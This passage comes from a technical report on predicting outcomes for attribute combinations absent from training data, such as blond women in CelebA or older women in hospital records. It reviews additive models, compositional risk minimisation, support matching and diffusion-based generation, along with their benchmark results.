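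The reliable test for any number of attributes is to check the definition with a computer. The analyst puts the codes of the seen cells in the rows of a matrix and calculates its rank, the largest number of rows of which none is a linear combination of the others. If adding the missing cell's code as another row increases the rank, the cell is out of reach.

### How many cells it takes

With m attributes of d values each, an additive model has a baseline and d − 1 numbers per attribute, so reaching every cell takes at least m(d − 1) + 1 seen cells. One way to meet this minimum is to see one cell and every cell that differs from it in exactly one attribute. With two attributes, that means one full row and one full column, or 2d − 1 cells. For the seven races and nine age bands in FairFace, 7 + 9 − 1 = 15 cells would be enough to reach all 63.

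Training data rarely follow such a neat design, so Mahajan and colleagues also ask how many cells one needs if they are drawn at random. In the appendix to their paper, they prove that about

2cd(m + 1 + ln d)

draws reach every cell with a probability of at least 1 − 1/c. Each draw picks one of the d^m cells with equal probability, and the same cell can come up more than once. A 90% guarantee corresponds to c = 10.

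| | 5 attributes, 4 values each | 10 attributes, 4 values each |
|---|---|---|
| All cells | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Fewest cells that reach all of them | 16 | 31 |
| Random draws for a 90% guarantee | 591 | 991 |

Doubling the number of attributes multiplies the number of cells by about a thousand, but the number of draws less than doubles. For five attributes, though, the bound is not very useful, because a 95% guarantee takes 1,182 draws, more than the number of cells in the table.

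The bound is loose, largely because its last step uses Markov's inequality, which takes into account only the average number of draws and not how that number varies. Far fewer draws should be enough. The most likely obstacle is that one of the 20 attribute values never comes up, and the chance of that after 30 draws is only about 0.4%.

The more serious limitation is that real gaps are not random. Suppose five attributes include ethnic group and hospital, and one ethnic group appears only at one hospital, which treats nobody else. Even if the data contained every combination this pattern allows, which is 640 of the 1,024 cells, none of the remaining 384 could be reached, because the effect of belonging to that ethnic group could not be separated from the effect of going to that hospital. Data on any one of the 384 missing cells would make all the others reachable. An analyst should therefore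 run the rank test on the actual data rather than rely on the number of cells observed.

### What noise adds

In practice, the means of the seen cells are estimates, not the exact values assumed so far, and their errors accumulate. Suppose each seen cell's mean has a standard error of 2 percentage points, as it would with 400 patients and a readmission rate of 20%. If the errors are independent, a prediction from three cells has a standard error of 2 × √3, or about 3.5 points. The standard error rises to about 4.5 points for a chain of five cells and 5.3 for a chain of seven.

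Two data sets can reach the same cells with different precision. In a table of four ethnic groups and four age bands, seven cells are enough to reach all 16. If the seven form one full row and one full column, each missing cell is predicted from three seen cells, with a standard error of 3.5 points. If they instead form a staircase, in which each step changes either the ethnic group or the age band, the missing cell in the far corner is predicted from all seven, with a standard error of 5.3 points.

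A longer chain also relies more on additivity. The error of the three-cell rule is one interaction contrast, while the error of a seven-cell chain is the sum of three such contrasts. If each were 2 points in the same direction, the prediction would be off by 6 points even with unlimited data.

The smallest cell can account for most of the prediction's uncertainty. If one of the three cells in the simple rule has 22 patients instead of 400 (the size of the smallest group in FairFace is also 22), and its rate is also 20%, its standard error is 8.5 points and the prediction's is 9. The missing cell can still be reached, but the prediction is too imprecise for most purposes.

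Extra cells reduce the noise because they create many chains to the same missing cell, and least squares averages over them. With one cell missing, the standard error of the prediction is 2.2 points in a table of three rows and three columns and 1.1 points in a table of seven rows and nine columns. The second figure is lower than the standard error of any single seen cell. Both figures are still valid only if the additive model is right.

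### From additive functions to chosen interactions

*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) studies models that add up a separate function of each feature, where the functions can have any shape. Dong and Ma proved that these models can extrapolate to unseen distributions if the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, which roughly means that no feature is close to being a linear combination of the others. In the example of the two hospitals, gender and hospital are perfectly correlated, so the condition fails. They describe their assumptions as stylised, but they knew of no earlier result for nonlinear models that didn't limit how much more common any kind of input could become after training. Such a limit excludes combinations with no training examples.

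For attributes with fixed values, Dong and Ma used a graph with a point for each value and a line for each seen combination. They showed that some extrapolation is possible if this graph is connected, which is the same as having a single component in the link test. Mahajan and colleagues added the bound on the number of random draws and described exactly which cells can be reached when the graph is not connected.

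Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, studied images with unlabelled attributes. Their model has to discover the attributes as hidden numbers, which a decoder turns into an image. In one of their examples, each image contains two balls, and the training images never show both balls high at once. An additive decoder draws a separate picture for each ball and adds the two together, so it can produce an image with both balls high. They call this ability to produce all combinations of familiar values Cartesian-product extrapolation. In experiments on simulated images, additive decoders extrapolated in this way and a non-additive one did not.

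This result assumes that attributes add up in the pixels, either directly or after a known transformation such as a logarithm. The hidden numbers must also vary continuously, as the height of a ball does, so the theory does not cover categories such as ethnic group. Mahajan and colleagues object that an object's shape, size and colour are unlikely to add up at any pixel. They also note that such a decoder produces only one image for each combination of hidden values, whereas a group of people corresponds to a distribution of photographs. This is partly why they assume additivity in the log-density instead.

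*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the affine hull but lets the analyst choose the code. In its models, a person's attributes change the distribution of hidden concepts, and the concepts generate the observed data. The main requirement is that differences between groups in the log-density of the concepts are linear in the code, apart from a normalising constant. The code can include extra positions for interactions, such as one that is 1 only for older women. This replaces simple additivity with the assumption that the only interactions are those the analyst has included.

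However, a longer code makes the hull smaller. Data without older women cannot determine the interaction between gender and age, so if the code has a position for that interaction, older women can no longer be reached from those data. Allowing for an interaction helps only if the training data include people who have it.

For binary attributes, Yi and colleagues give a set of training cells that is always sufficient to reach every cell. The analyst lists the attributes and interactions to allow, including all the smaller combinations within each interaction. The set contains the cell with none of the attributes and, for each entry on the list, the cell with only that entry's attributes. With ten attributes and all pairwise interactions, this takes 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 cells out of 1,024, compared with 11 for the purely additive model. With three attributes, it gives the seven-cell formula from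 the previous section.

### Learning an interaction without seeing the combination

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, try to predict interactions from data in which only one factor is active at a time. A typical use is to predict the effect of two drugs together from experiments on each drug alone. Their method, DExtrI, fits a model of the form

Y = Σ fj(Xj) + Σ gk(βk·X + hk(ε))

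The first sum is an ordinary additive model, with one function per factor. Each term in the second sum adds random noise ε to a weighted total of several factors and passes the result through a curve gk, which creates the interaction. The second sum must always rise or always fall as ε increases.

An invented example shows why it matters where the noise enters. Suppose an outcome equals exp(X1 + X2 + ε), where X1 and X2 are the doses of two drugs and the median of ε is zero. Without any drugs, the median outcome is 1. One unit of either drug multiplies the median and every other percentile by 2.72. If the drug added to the outcome instead, every percentile would rise by the same amount. The model can therefore learn the shape of the curve from the single-drug experiments and infer that both drugs together give a median of 7.39. Adding the separate effects would give 4.44. In this simple case,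 the method in effect uses changes in the spread of outcomes to work out the scale on which the effects add.

DExtrI thus replaces additivity with the assumptions that the factors combine as a weighted total inside a curve and that the noise also enters inside the curve. If a drug made outcomes more variable for some unrelated reason, the method could wrongly treat this as evidence of an interaction. The theory also requires several technical conditions on the curves and the noise, and the neural networks that Šola and colleagues use do not enforce all of them.

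Demographic groups fit this theory badly because it requires each factor to vary over a continuous range, as a dose does, and gender and ethnic group do not. Yes/no outcomes such as readmission pose a further problem. A group's readmission rate determines its whole distribution of outcomes, so the spread provides no separate information from which to infer a curve.

Šola and colleagues trained DExtrI only on single drugs, then measured its mean squared error on drug combinations in two large collections of cancer drug experiments. In the O'Neil data (38 drugs and 39 cancer cell lines), its error was 1.05, compared with 1.68 for an additive neural network. In the ALMANAC data (101 drugs), the additive network did better, with an error of 0.73 compared with DExtrI's 0.82. They knew which assumption worked better in each collection only because they had measurements of the combinations.

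## Classifiers built to handle missing combinations

The previous sections used the additive assumption to predict one number for each group, such as a readmission rate. A classifier has to label each photograph or comment separately, and photographs of blond women differ in many ways. To recognise blond women when its training data includes none, a classifier needs an assumption about what photographs of them look like.

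### Additivity in the log-density

Mahajan and colleagues assume that the inputs follow an additive energy distribution. For an input x from a group with attribute values z1, …, zm, the probability density is

p(x|z) = exp(−E1(x, z1) − … − Em(x, zm)) / Z(z)

Each E is an energy, a function that is low when the input fits the attribute value and high when it does not. The normalising constant Z(z) makes the density integrate to one. In CelebA, one energy depends on the photograph and the gender, and the other on the photograph and the hair colour. A photograph is typical of blond women only if it fits both "woman" and "blond".

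This allows a lot of variety within a group, because each energy can be any function of the whole photograph. It can depend on lighting, pose and hairstyle, and on combinations of them. Mahajan and colleagues also give the example of online comments, with one energy for whether a comment is toxic and another for the demographic group it mentions.

But no energy depends on two attributes at once, so the model cannot predict a feature that appears only at their intersection. Suppose a data set has no younger women, and the only input is whether a patient's record mentions pregnancy. With a single yes/no input, an additive energy distribution is the same as adding effects in log-odds. So if clerical errors put a pregnancy in 0.1% of the records of younger men, older men and older women, the model predicts a rate of 0.1% for younger women too.

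The same problem can arise in text. Some phrases are harmless when said about most people but insulting when said about one religious group. If the training data contained no toxic comments about that group, the model would predict that such a phrase is no more common in toxic comments about the group than in polite ones.

The method also assumes that each group's inputs have the same distribution in training and in use, which is the first condition in the definition of compositional shift. The CelebA test almost guarantees this, because the training and test photographs come from the same collection. The assumption would fail in the earlier example, where all the older women come from a clinic with a different scanner.

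### Why ordinary training fails

The four Gaussian clouds from the previous section, with the one centred at (−1, −1) missing from the training data, show why ERM goes wrong. The best possible classifier for the three training groups assigns the upper right quadrant to the cloud at (1, 1) and splits the rest of the plane between the other two groups along a diagonal through the centre of the missing cloud. It therefore assigns almost every point from the missing group to one of those two groups, getting one attribute right and the other wrong.

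Predicting the attributes separately doesn't help. For either attribute, the best classifier for these training data misclassifies slightly more than half of the missing group. If the data included all four groups, the best classifier would be right on 84% of that group.

Even before any group is removed, a classifier trained on CelebA can use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour. The counts in *SAGE* (2026) imply that only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men, compared with 22,880 of blond women and 66,874 of non-blond men. A rule that labels every man as non-blond is therefore right for 98% of the men. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that classifiers typically learn to use "man" as a clue to hair colour because of this kind of correlation. Removing the blond men from the training set makes the rule correct for every man who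 remains.

### How compositional risk minimisation works

Fitting the energies directly would require Z(z), an integral over every possible photograph, which is usually impossible to compute. Mahajan and colleagues' method, compositional risk minimisation (CRM), avoids the integral by training a classifier instead of a full model of photographs.

CRM starts with a standard image network and adds a layer that outputs one score for each attribute value. The score is the negative of the energy, so a high score means a good fit. A group's score is the sum of its values' scores. For each group in the training data, CRM adds the logarithm of the group's share of the data, subtracts a number called the bias, and converts the results into probabilities. The network learns to predict hair colour and gender together.

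Suppose the network scores a photograph of a blond woman 3 for woman, 0 for man, 2 for blond and 0 for not blond (invented figures). The totals are 3 for non-blond women, 2 for blond men and 0 for non-blond men. If these three groups have equal shares and biases of zero, the classifier gives a probability of 74% that the hair is not blond. The same scores give a total of 5 for blond women. If CRM adds this group with the same share as the others, the probability of blond hair becomes 88%.

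The example leaves out the main difficulty, which is the bias. The bias stands for the logarithm of the normalising constant Z(z), and each group needs its own because Z(z) usually doesn't split into one part per attribute. Training can find the bias for the three groups with data but not for blond women. If the correct bias for blond women were 3 instead of zero, the probability of blond hair in the example would be 41%, and the classifier would answer "not blond".

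CRM therefore calculates the missing group's bias after training, using only the training photographs:

B*(z) = log of the average, over training inputs x, of exp(s(x, z)) / D(x)

Here s(x, z) is the score of the missing group for input x, and D(x) is the sum of exp(score + log share − bias) over the groups in the training data. If the first stage of training went perfectly, D(x) can be treated as the density of x in the training data. Dividing by it corrects for some kinds of photograph being more common than others, so an average over training photographs can approximate an integral over all possible photographs. The estimate depends most on the training photographs that look most like blond women, and there may be few of these.

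When the classifier is in use, CRM replaces the groups' training shares with new shares that include the missing group. Mahajan and colleagues recommend equal shares unless the developer knows the real ones. The classifier adds the probabilities for blond women and blond men to get the probability of blond hair, so it doesn't need the person's gender as an input.

CRM's probabilities are provably exact if the inputs follow an additive energy distribution, the missing group is in the affine hull of the training groups, the first stage of training is perfect, and the new shares are correct. For the four clouds, CRM correctly assigns one quadrant to each group, apart from small errors due to the limited sample.

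### Tests with one group removed

Mahajan and colleagues tested CRM on six standard benchmarks, leaving the test data unchanged in each. In five of them, they removed one group from the training data and from the validation data, which they used to choose settings such as the learning rate. They repeated this for every group in turn and averaged the results. The sixth, a collection of object photographs called NICO++, already lacked 23 of its 360 groups in training, so they only had to remove those groups from the validation data.

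They compared CRM with ERM and with several methods for helping rare groups. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. Logit correction adjusts the classifier's scores for how often each label occurs with each attribute value, which makes shortcuts less useful. Neither was designed for empty groups. A missing group has no training loss for GroupDRO to reduce, and its frequency is zero, so logit correction has no finite logarithm to use.

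The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent with a group missing and, in brackets, on the original benchmark.

| Benchmark | Label and attribute | ERM | GroupDRO | Logit correction | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair colour, gender | 39.0 (52.0) | 67.8 (91.0) | 57.4 (90.0) | 81.8 (89.0) |
| CivilComments | toxicity, group mentioned | 55.9 (61.0) | 61.6 (64.7) | 65.7 (67.3) | 67.9 (70.0) |
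| Waterbirds | type of bird, background | 43.0 (62.3) | 42.3 (87.3) | 75.5 (88.7) | 78.7 (86.0) |
| MetaShift | cat or dog, indoors or outdoors | 60.5 (63.0) | 63.8 (80.7) | 68.2 (80.0) | 73.4 (74.7) |
| MultiNLI | relation between two sentences, negation | 7.5 (68.0) | 34.3 (57.0) | 54.3 (74.3) | 58.7 (74.7) |
| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object, 6 contexts | 35.3 (35.3) | 36.7 (33.7) | 35.3 (35.3) | 40.3 (39.0) |

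On the original CelebA benchmark, GroupDRO, logit correction and CRM scored within 2 points of one another. When a group was missing, GroupDRO lost 23 points and logit correction lost 33, but CRM lost only 7. A method's performance on rare groups is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on missing ones.

The other gains are smaller. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, CRM beat logit correction by about 2 points on average across 16 cases, but in one of them it scored 60.0% to logit correction's 70.7%. On NICO++, CRM led GroupDRO by about 4 points, which is within the 4.3-point standard error of CRM's own result.

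The CelebA average also conceals large differences between the four missing groups:

| Missing group | ERM | GroupDRO | Logit correction | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 27.7 | 51.7 | 55.3 | 88.0 |
| Blond women | 4.0 | 71.7 | 21.0 | 73.3 |
| Non-blond men | 86.7 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| Non-blond women | 37.7 | 75.0 | 82.3 | 81.0 |

CRM's advantage is greatest when blond men are missing. When blond women are missing instead, as in the example at the start of this report, GroupDRO comes within 2 points of CRM. Removing blond women also leaves blond hair in only 1% of the remaining training photographs. ERM's overall accuracy in that test is 87%, which a classifier would also get by labeling everyone non-blond.

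When non-blond men are missing, ERM slightly outperforms CRM. The remaining men are all blond, so the shortcut would be to classify men as blond, but there are only 1,387 of them. ERM probably does so well because the classifier loses little by ignoring this shortcut and can learn about hair colour from more than 94,000 photographs of women. The harm from a missing group thus depends on how much of the remaining data supports the wrong rule.

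The test data limit the precision of these figures. According to the counts in *SAGE*, only 180 of the 19,962 test photographs show blond men. An accuracy of 88% on 180 photographs has a standard error of about 2.4 points from the choice of photographs alone. Mahajan and colleagues report a standard error of 0.6 points for CRM in this case, but it reflects only the variation between three training runs.

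### What the bias and the new shares contribute

Mahajan and colleagues also tested CRM with parts changed. When they kept the biases from training instead of calculating new ones, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.8% to 58.9%, with similar drops on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Including the fourth group in the classifier is therefore not enough without the new biases.

On CelebA and CivilComments the equal shares matter even more, while on the other four benchmarks the calculated biases matter more. When the researchers replaced the equal shares with the groups' actual shares of the test data, overall accuracy on CelebA rose from 91.1% to 94.3%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 34.1%, below ERM's. Blond men make up less than 1% of the test photographs, so a classifier that uses the actual shares needs very strong evidence to label a man as blond. CRM does well on the worst group partly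 because it treats rare groups as if they were common. A developer who wants accurate probabilities for each person would need to use the actual shares and accept more mistakes on the rare groups.

### More attributes and more missing groups

Another CelebA test used hair colour, gender and whether the person wears glasses, a hat or earrings. These five attributes make 32 groups, and the researchers removed one at a time. CRM's worst-group accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 34.3% for logit correction, 11.2% for GroupDRO and 0.9% for ERM. CRM gives each attribute its own energy. The other methods treated the four attributes other than hair colour as a single attribute with 16 values, so they couldn't use what they learned about glasses on women to make predictions for men with glasses.

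Much of the difficulty in this test comes from groups that are rare rather than missing. Even when the training data included every group, ERM and GroupDRO had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The 180 blond men in the test data are split among eight combinations of glasses, hats and earrings, so some groups must have very few photographs. Logit correction scored 52.0% with no group removed, but with a standard error of 26 points. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

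Removing one group at a time is also a mild test, since real data may lack many groups. Mahajan and colleagues used simulated data to test CRM with many groups missing. With two attributes of 10 to 50 values each, CRM still predicted an attribute with about 90% accuracy when only 20% of the groups were in the training data. With seven to nine binary attributes, CRM trained on 10% of the groups stayed within 10 points of its accuracy on complete data. But they generated the data from an additive energy distribution, so these simulations test whether CRM can exploit additivity when it holds exactly.

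Which groups are missing matters as well as how many. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports a test on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. Training without landbirds on water and waterbirds on land reduced GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy from 82.2% to 27.6%. CRM's guarantee doesn't cover this case either, because the two remaining groups pair each type of bird with only one background, which puts the missing groups outside the affine hull. One remedy is to create the missing combinations artificially, for instance by giving the birds new backgrounds.

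### From blond men to older women

In all six benchmarks, a group is a label paired with one other attribute. Blond men, for example, are at an intersection of gender and hair colour, but hair colour is the label the classifier has to predict. Even in the test with five attributes, only gender is demographic. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that the attribute in CivilComments is the mention of a demographic group. That attribute describes the comment, not the person who wrote it. None of these tests removes people who share two demographic attributes, such as older women.

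ERM's failure on blond women is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform at a hospital with no data on older women. The CelebA training data had over 70,000 women, all with the same label, so a model could predict their label perfectly from gender alone. Each of the hospital's three groups includes both patients who were readmitted and patients who were not, so neither age nor gender perfectly predicts readmission. ERM can still be wrong about older women, but the training data pushes it much less strongly towards one wrong answer.

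CRM can handle the hospital's problem if the developer treats readmission as a third attribute beside age and gender. Two of the eight combinations are then missing, older women who were readmitted and older women who were not, and both are in the affine hull of the other six. But a little algebra shows what the additive energy distribution now implies. The log-odds of readmission for a patient with medical record x become

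(a function of x) + (a constant for the patient's group)

A high blood sugar reading must then shift the log-odds by the same amount for a younger man as for an older woman. If a high reading is a more serious sign in older women, the classifier will underestimate their risk, and no data on the other three groups can reveal the mistake.

CRM also needs the missing group's readmission rate, because the new shares include it. Equal shares imply that half of all older women are readmitted, compared with the additive estimate of 24% in the earlier example. For an older woman whose record contained no evidence either way, CRM would give a risk of 50%. This may be acceptable if the aim is to recognise both outcomes equally well. But a hospital that wants actual risks has to supply the rate, and without data on older women it must extrapolate that rate.

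Mahajan and colleagues name the need for attribute labels as a key limitation. CRM needs these labels for every training example, though not for the people it makes predictions about. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out that demographic information may be missing, inaccessible or restricted by regulation. A possible extension of CRM would infer the attributes first. Errors in that step could be serious, because placing a few people in the wrong group can make a combination that is absent from the data appear to be present.

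### Using unlabelled data from deployment

Sometimes a group is missing only from the labelled data. A hospital may have records of older women but not yet know which of them were readmitted. Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) propose a method for such cases in *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching*. Their training data still need both the label and the attribute, but they add a second data set, the deployment set, that has neither. It comes from the setting where the model will be used and must contain every combination.

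They explain the idea with handwritten digits. Suppose the labelled data contain green 2s, purple 2s and green 4s, but no purple 4s, and the task is to tell 2s from 4s. The method trains a network called an encoder to turn each image into a list of numbers, from which a classifier predicts the digit. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to tell whether a small set of these encoded images came from the labelled data or the deployment set. The encoder is trained to make this impossible. As long as the encoding reveals colour, the discriminator can identify the deployment set by its purple 4s, so the encoder has to remove colour.

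Each set drawn from the deployment data should contain all four combinations in equal numbers. Because this data has no labels, Kehrenberg and colleagues first sort the images into four clusters by similarity and then draw equally from each. In a set from the labelled data, extra green 4s replace the missing purple 4s, so the encoder has to make purple 4s look like green 4s. If extra purple 2s were used instead, the encoder would learn to keep the colour and remove the digit.

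In 30 runs with the coloured digits, ordinary training and three other methods did no better than chance on the colour with the missing digit. With clustering, the new method correctly classified around 95% or more of the digits in the worse-off colour, even in its worst run. It was less reliable when the labelled data had no purple digits at all. The encoder could then pair green 2s with purple 4s and still satisfy the training objective, and nothing in the data ruled this out.

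Kehrenberg and colleagues also used CelebA, but they predicted whether a person is smiling, so their results are not comparable with CRM's. They removed each of the four combinations of smiling and gender in turn. Their method matched or beat all the competing methods that had no access to hidden labels. It often did better with random draws from the deployment set than with clustering, because only about 60% of the photographs from the missing group ended up in the right cluster and the four groups are not very different in size.

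Their test on census income data is closer to the problem of fairness. In the data, 30% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers removed all the high-earning women from the labelled part. Clustering gave higher accuracy than random draws, and balancing the sets with the true labels gave higher accuracy still. But the results varied a lot between runs, and even with complete data, classifiers reach only about 85% accuracy on this task.

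Support matching avoids the additive assumption but makes others. It treats the attribute as irrelevant to the label, which is reasonable for the colour of a digit. But older women may have a different readmission risk from other patients with the same records, and an encoder that has removed age and gender cannot account for this. The method also does not help with people who are absent from both the labelled and unlabelled data.

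*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses a related set-up to classify hair colour in CelebA. Three groups have labels, and the 1,387 blond men form a separate unlabelled set. This makes the task easier in one respect, because the developer knows which photographs belong to the missing group.

Kehrenberg and colleagues have to find the missing group by clustering, which requires knowing how many combinations the deployment set contains. For data about people, they suggest that this number could come from census data. They also warn that a clustering algorithm can easily overlook a small group in favour of a larger, less meaningful one. A group missing from the labelled data may well be small in the unlabelled data too.

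## What neural networks do with new combinations of attributes

CRM's designers built it to have one score per attribute value. An ordinary network has no layer for such scores, but it might learn to represent attributes additively, which would give it a basis for handling combinations missing from its training data. Researchers have looked for this additive structure inside image classifiers and have tested whether image generators and language models can handle new combinations of human attributes.

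### Additive structure inside a network

An image network turns each image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding or representation, and its last layer makes predictions from that list. The representation is linearly factored if the embedding of every combination is a sum of one vector per attribute value:

embedding(blond woman) = v(woman) + v(blond)

The rule for a missing fourth cell then gives the embedding of blond women from the embeddings of the other three groups. The equation can hold only approximately, because photographs of the same combination differ. Researchers therefore measure how much of the variation between embeddings the sums account for.

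Additive outcomes and additive energies are properties of the data. Whether readmission rates or the log-density of photographs are additive doesn't depend on any trained network. A linearly factored representation is a property of one trained network, and it can exist without either kind of additivity. For example, a network could have separate vectors for "woman" and "older", but its later layers could raise the predicted risk only for people with both attributes, so its predictions would contain an interaction.

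Even with a linearly factored representation and a linear last layer, a classifier can get the missing group wrong. Suppose it answers "blond" when a score is positive, and that after training the average score is −3 for non-blond women, −1 for non-blond men and +1 for blond men. The classifier is right about all three groups. Because the score is additive, the average for blond women is −3 + 1 − (−1) = −1, so the classifier labels them non-blond. It treats a female face as evidence against blond hair, the same shortcut that made ERM fail. If training had instead pushed the scores to exactly 0 for all non-blond people and 1 for all blond people, blond women would have scored 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 and been classified correctly.

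### More combinations or more images

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) examines when networks learn this structure. Its images show simple shapes, coloured digits and animals, not people. Each experiment uses two attributes, such as colour and shape, with n values each. The training data contain k combinations for every value, or nk of the n² possible combinations, and the rest are for testing. The researchers trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, to name both attributes. They kept the version that did best on the test combinations, so the results look better than a developer with no data on those combinations could expect.

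The networks still did badly on small tables. With three values per attribute and two combinations per value, the training data cover six of the nine cells, and an additive model could make predictions for the other three. The networks were almost perfect on the familiar combinations, but their accuracy at recognising digits dropped by around 78% on the new ones. Accuracy dropped by only 3% for shape orientation in one data set and 17% for object colour in another. A network may learn the easier attribute properly and use it as a shortcut to the harder one.

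Accuracy on new combinations improved when Uselis and colleagues added values per attribute while keeping the number of images fixed, and when they added combinations per value. With four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80% on new ones. But this experiment used only one combination per value, so each colour always came with the same shape. As with the maternity hospital and the veterans' hospital, no amount of such data can separate the two attributes, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether more images would help when the observed combinations do separate them.

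To see what the networks had learned, the researchers examined embeddings of all the combinations, including the unseen ones. They checked whether a linear classifier trained on every combination could read off each attribute, and whether the embeddings were close to sums of one vector per value. The results fell into three phases:

| Share of combinations in training | Can a linear classifier read the attributes? | Additive structure | Accuracy on new combinations |
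|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Not reliably (under 80%) | Little | About chance |
| 25 to 75% | Yes (100%) | Beginning to appear | 60 to 80% |
| Over 75% | Yes | Sums explain over 80% of the variation | Over 90% on most data sets |

In the middle phase, the networks contain all the information about both attributes but do not yet represent it additively. After that, additivity and accuracy rise together, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other, since both also rise with the variety of the training data.

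Uselis and colleagues also prove that if a representation is perfectly linearly factored, two combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that labels every unseen combination correctly. With two attributes of ten values each, this means 20 of the 100 cells, one more than the minimum of 19 for an additive model. The theorem assumes that the vectors for the values are linearly independent, apart from one unavoidable redundancy (adding a constant vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape leaves the representation unchanged). Linear independence is impossible if the embedding has too few dimensions for the number of values.

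The seen cells must also form a single connected component, and seeing each value in two combinations doesn't guarantee this. For instance, with four ethnic groups and four age bands, groups A and B might appear only in the two younger bands and groups C and D only in the two older ones, which makes two components.

A network that has already learned additive structure needs few combinations to use it, but in these experiments networks needed most of the combinations to learn it. A developer whose data lack most of the combinations could instead start from a network already trained on a larger and more varied collection. Uselis and colleagues tried this with several networks, including CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. They left the networks unchanged and estimated a vector for each attribute value from two combinations. On every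 data set, the best network recognised at least one attribute in new combinations with over 90% accuracy. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes, but none of the networks was perfect, so their representations are only partly additive.

### Some attribute pairs are harder than others

Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 image networks on six collections of pictures of objects. They varied how unfamiliar the test combinations were. In the easier tests, every pair of attribute values occurs somewhere in training and only the full combination is new. In the hardest test of new combinations, some pairs never occur together in training. For data about people, the easier tests would be like lacking only older Black women, and the hardest like lacking all older women. On two collections,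 most networks were almost perfect in the easier tests but performed poorly in the hardest one.

The researchers also held out combinations of just two attributes at a time. Most networks did consistently worse on certain pairs, such as shape and size, than on others, possibly because shape and size both depend on an object's outline, whereas colour is visible separately. Good results on new combinations of one pair of attributes are not much evidence that a network will do well on another pair. A face classifier that does well on new combinations of gender and hair colour could still fail on new combinations of gender and age.

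Giving each attribute its own network raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points over the best ordinary design, but required four to seven times as many parameters in a comparison based on a small standard network. To use fewer parameters, Camposampiero and colleagues separated only the first layer and let the attributes share the rest. On a collection of abstract visual puzzles, the standard network named all the attributes correctly in 11% of new combinations, the partly separated network in 66% and fully separate networks in 76%.

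In Camposampiero and colleagues' experiments, networks pretrained on a large photograph collection generally did worse than networks trained from scratch, the opposite of what Uselis and colleagues found. Uselis and colleagues left the pretrained networks unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, whereas Camposampiero and colleagues continued training the networks. That further training may have damaged any additive structure the networks had.

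### Generating faces that were not in the training data

An image generator faces the problem in reverse, since it receives the attributes and has to produce the image. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, trained generators on CelebA without the blond women. They used diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step, the model estimates a direction, the change to the image that would increase its log-density fastest. To combine two attributes, one can add directions:

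direction(woman and blond) = direction(woman) + direction(blond) − direction(no attribute specified)

This formula is correct if hair colour and gender are independent given the image. This independence is a special case of an additive energy distribution. But an ordinary diffusion model learns the wrong direction for "blond", because every blond person in its training data is a man. When Gaudi and colleagues asked for blond women, some of the faces had beards. Overall, the generated images matched the requested attributes only 41% of the time, compared with 97% for a model trained on all four groups.

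Their method, CoInD, adds a penalty during training whenever the two sides of the formula differ for a combination in the data. This stops the model from treating "blond" as "blond man", and the match with the requested attributes rises to 85%.

Gaudi and colleagues then generated 20,000 images, split evenly among the four combinations, and trained a hair-colour classifier on them. The table compares this classifier with others trained on real photographs, which again included no blond women.

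| Training images | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, ERM | 87.0% | 4.0% |
| Real photographs, CRM | 93.0% | 73.3% |
| Generated by an ordinary diffusion model | 90.0% | 55.8% |
| Generated by CoInD | 84.1% | 80.7% |

CoInD has the best worst-group accuracy but the lowest overall accuracy. The comparison with CRM is rough, because Gaudi and colleagues took the figures for real photographs from the CRM paper but used images of 64 by 64 pixels in their own work. The ordinary generator also helps a lot, even though many of its images are wrong. Part of the benefit probably comes from balanced labels, since half of the generated images are labelled "blond", compared with about 1% of the real training photographs once the blond women are removed.

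Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test, with more groups removed, in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* They used three attributes from CelebA: gender, smiling or not, and black or blond hair. They trained generators on one combination and the three that differ from it in a single attribute, with 10,000 photographs of each. Four is the fewest combinations from which an additive model can cover all eight. They then asked the generators for the combination furthest from the training data, which differs from each of the four in at least two attributes.

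The researchers generated 100 faces with each model, found the real photograph most similar to each face, and checked whether it showed the requested combination. It did for 27% of the faces from DiT, a diffusion model, and 21% of those from MaskGIT, which builds an image from a fixed vocabulary of small pieces. An extra training objective raised MaskGIT's score to 31%. Guessing would give 12.5% if each of the eight combinations had the same number of photographs. With 100 faces per model, each figure has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain. When the researchers looked at the five most similar photographs instead of one, DiT came first with 36%.

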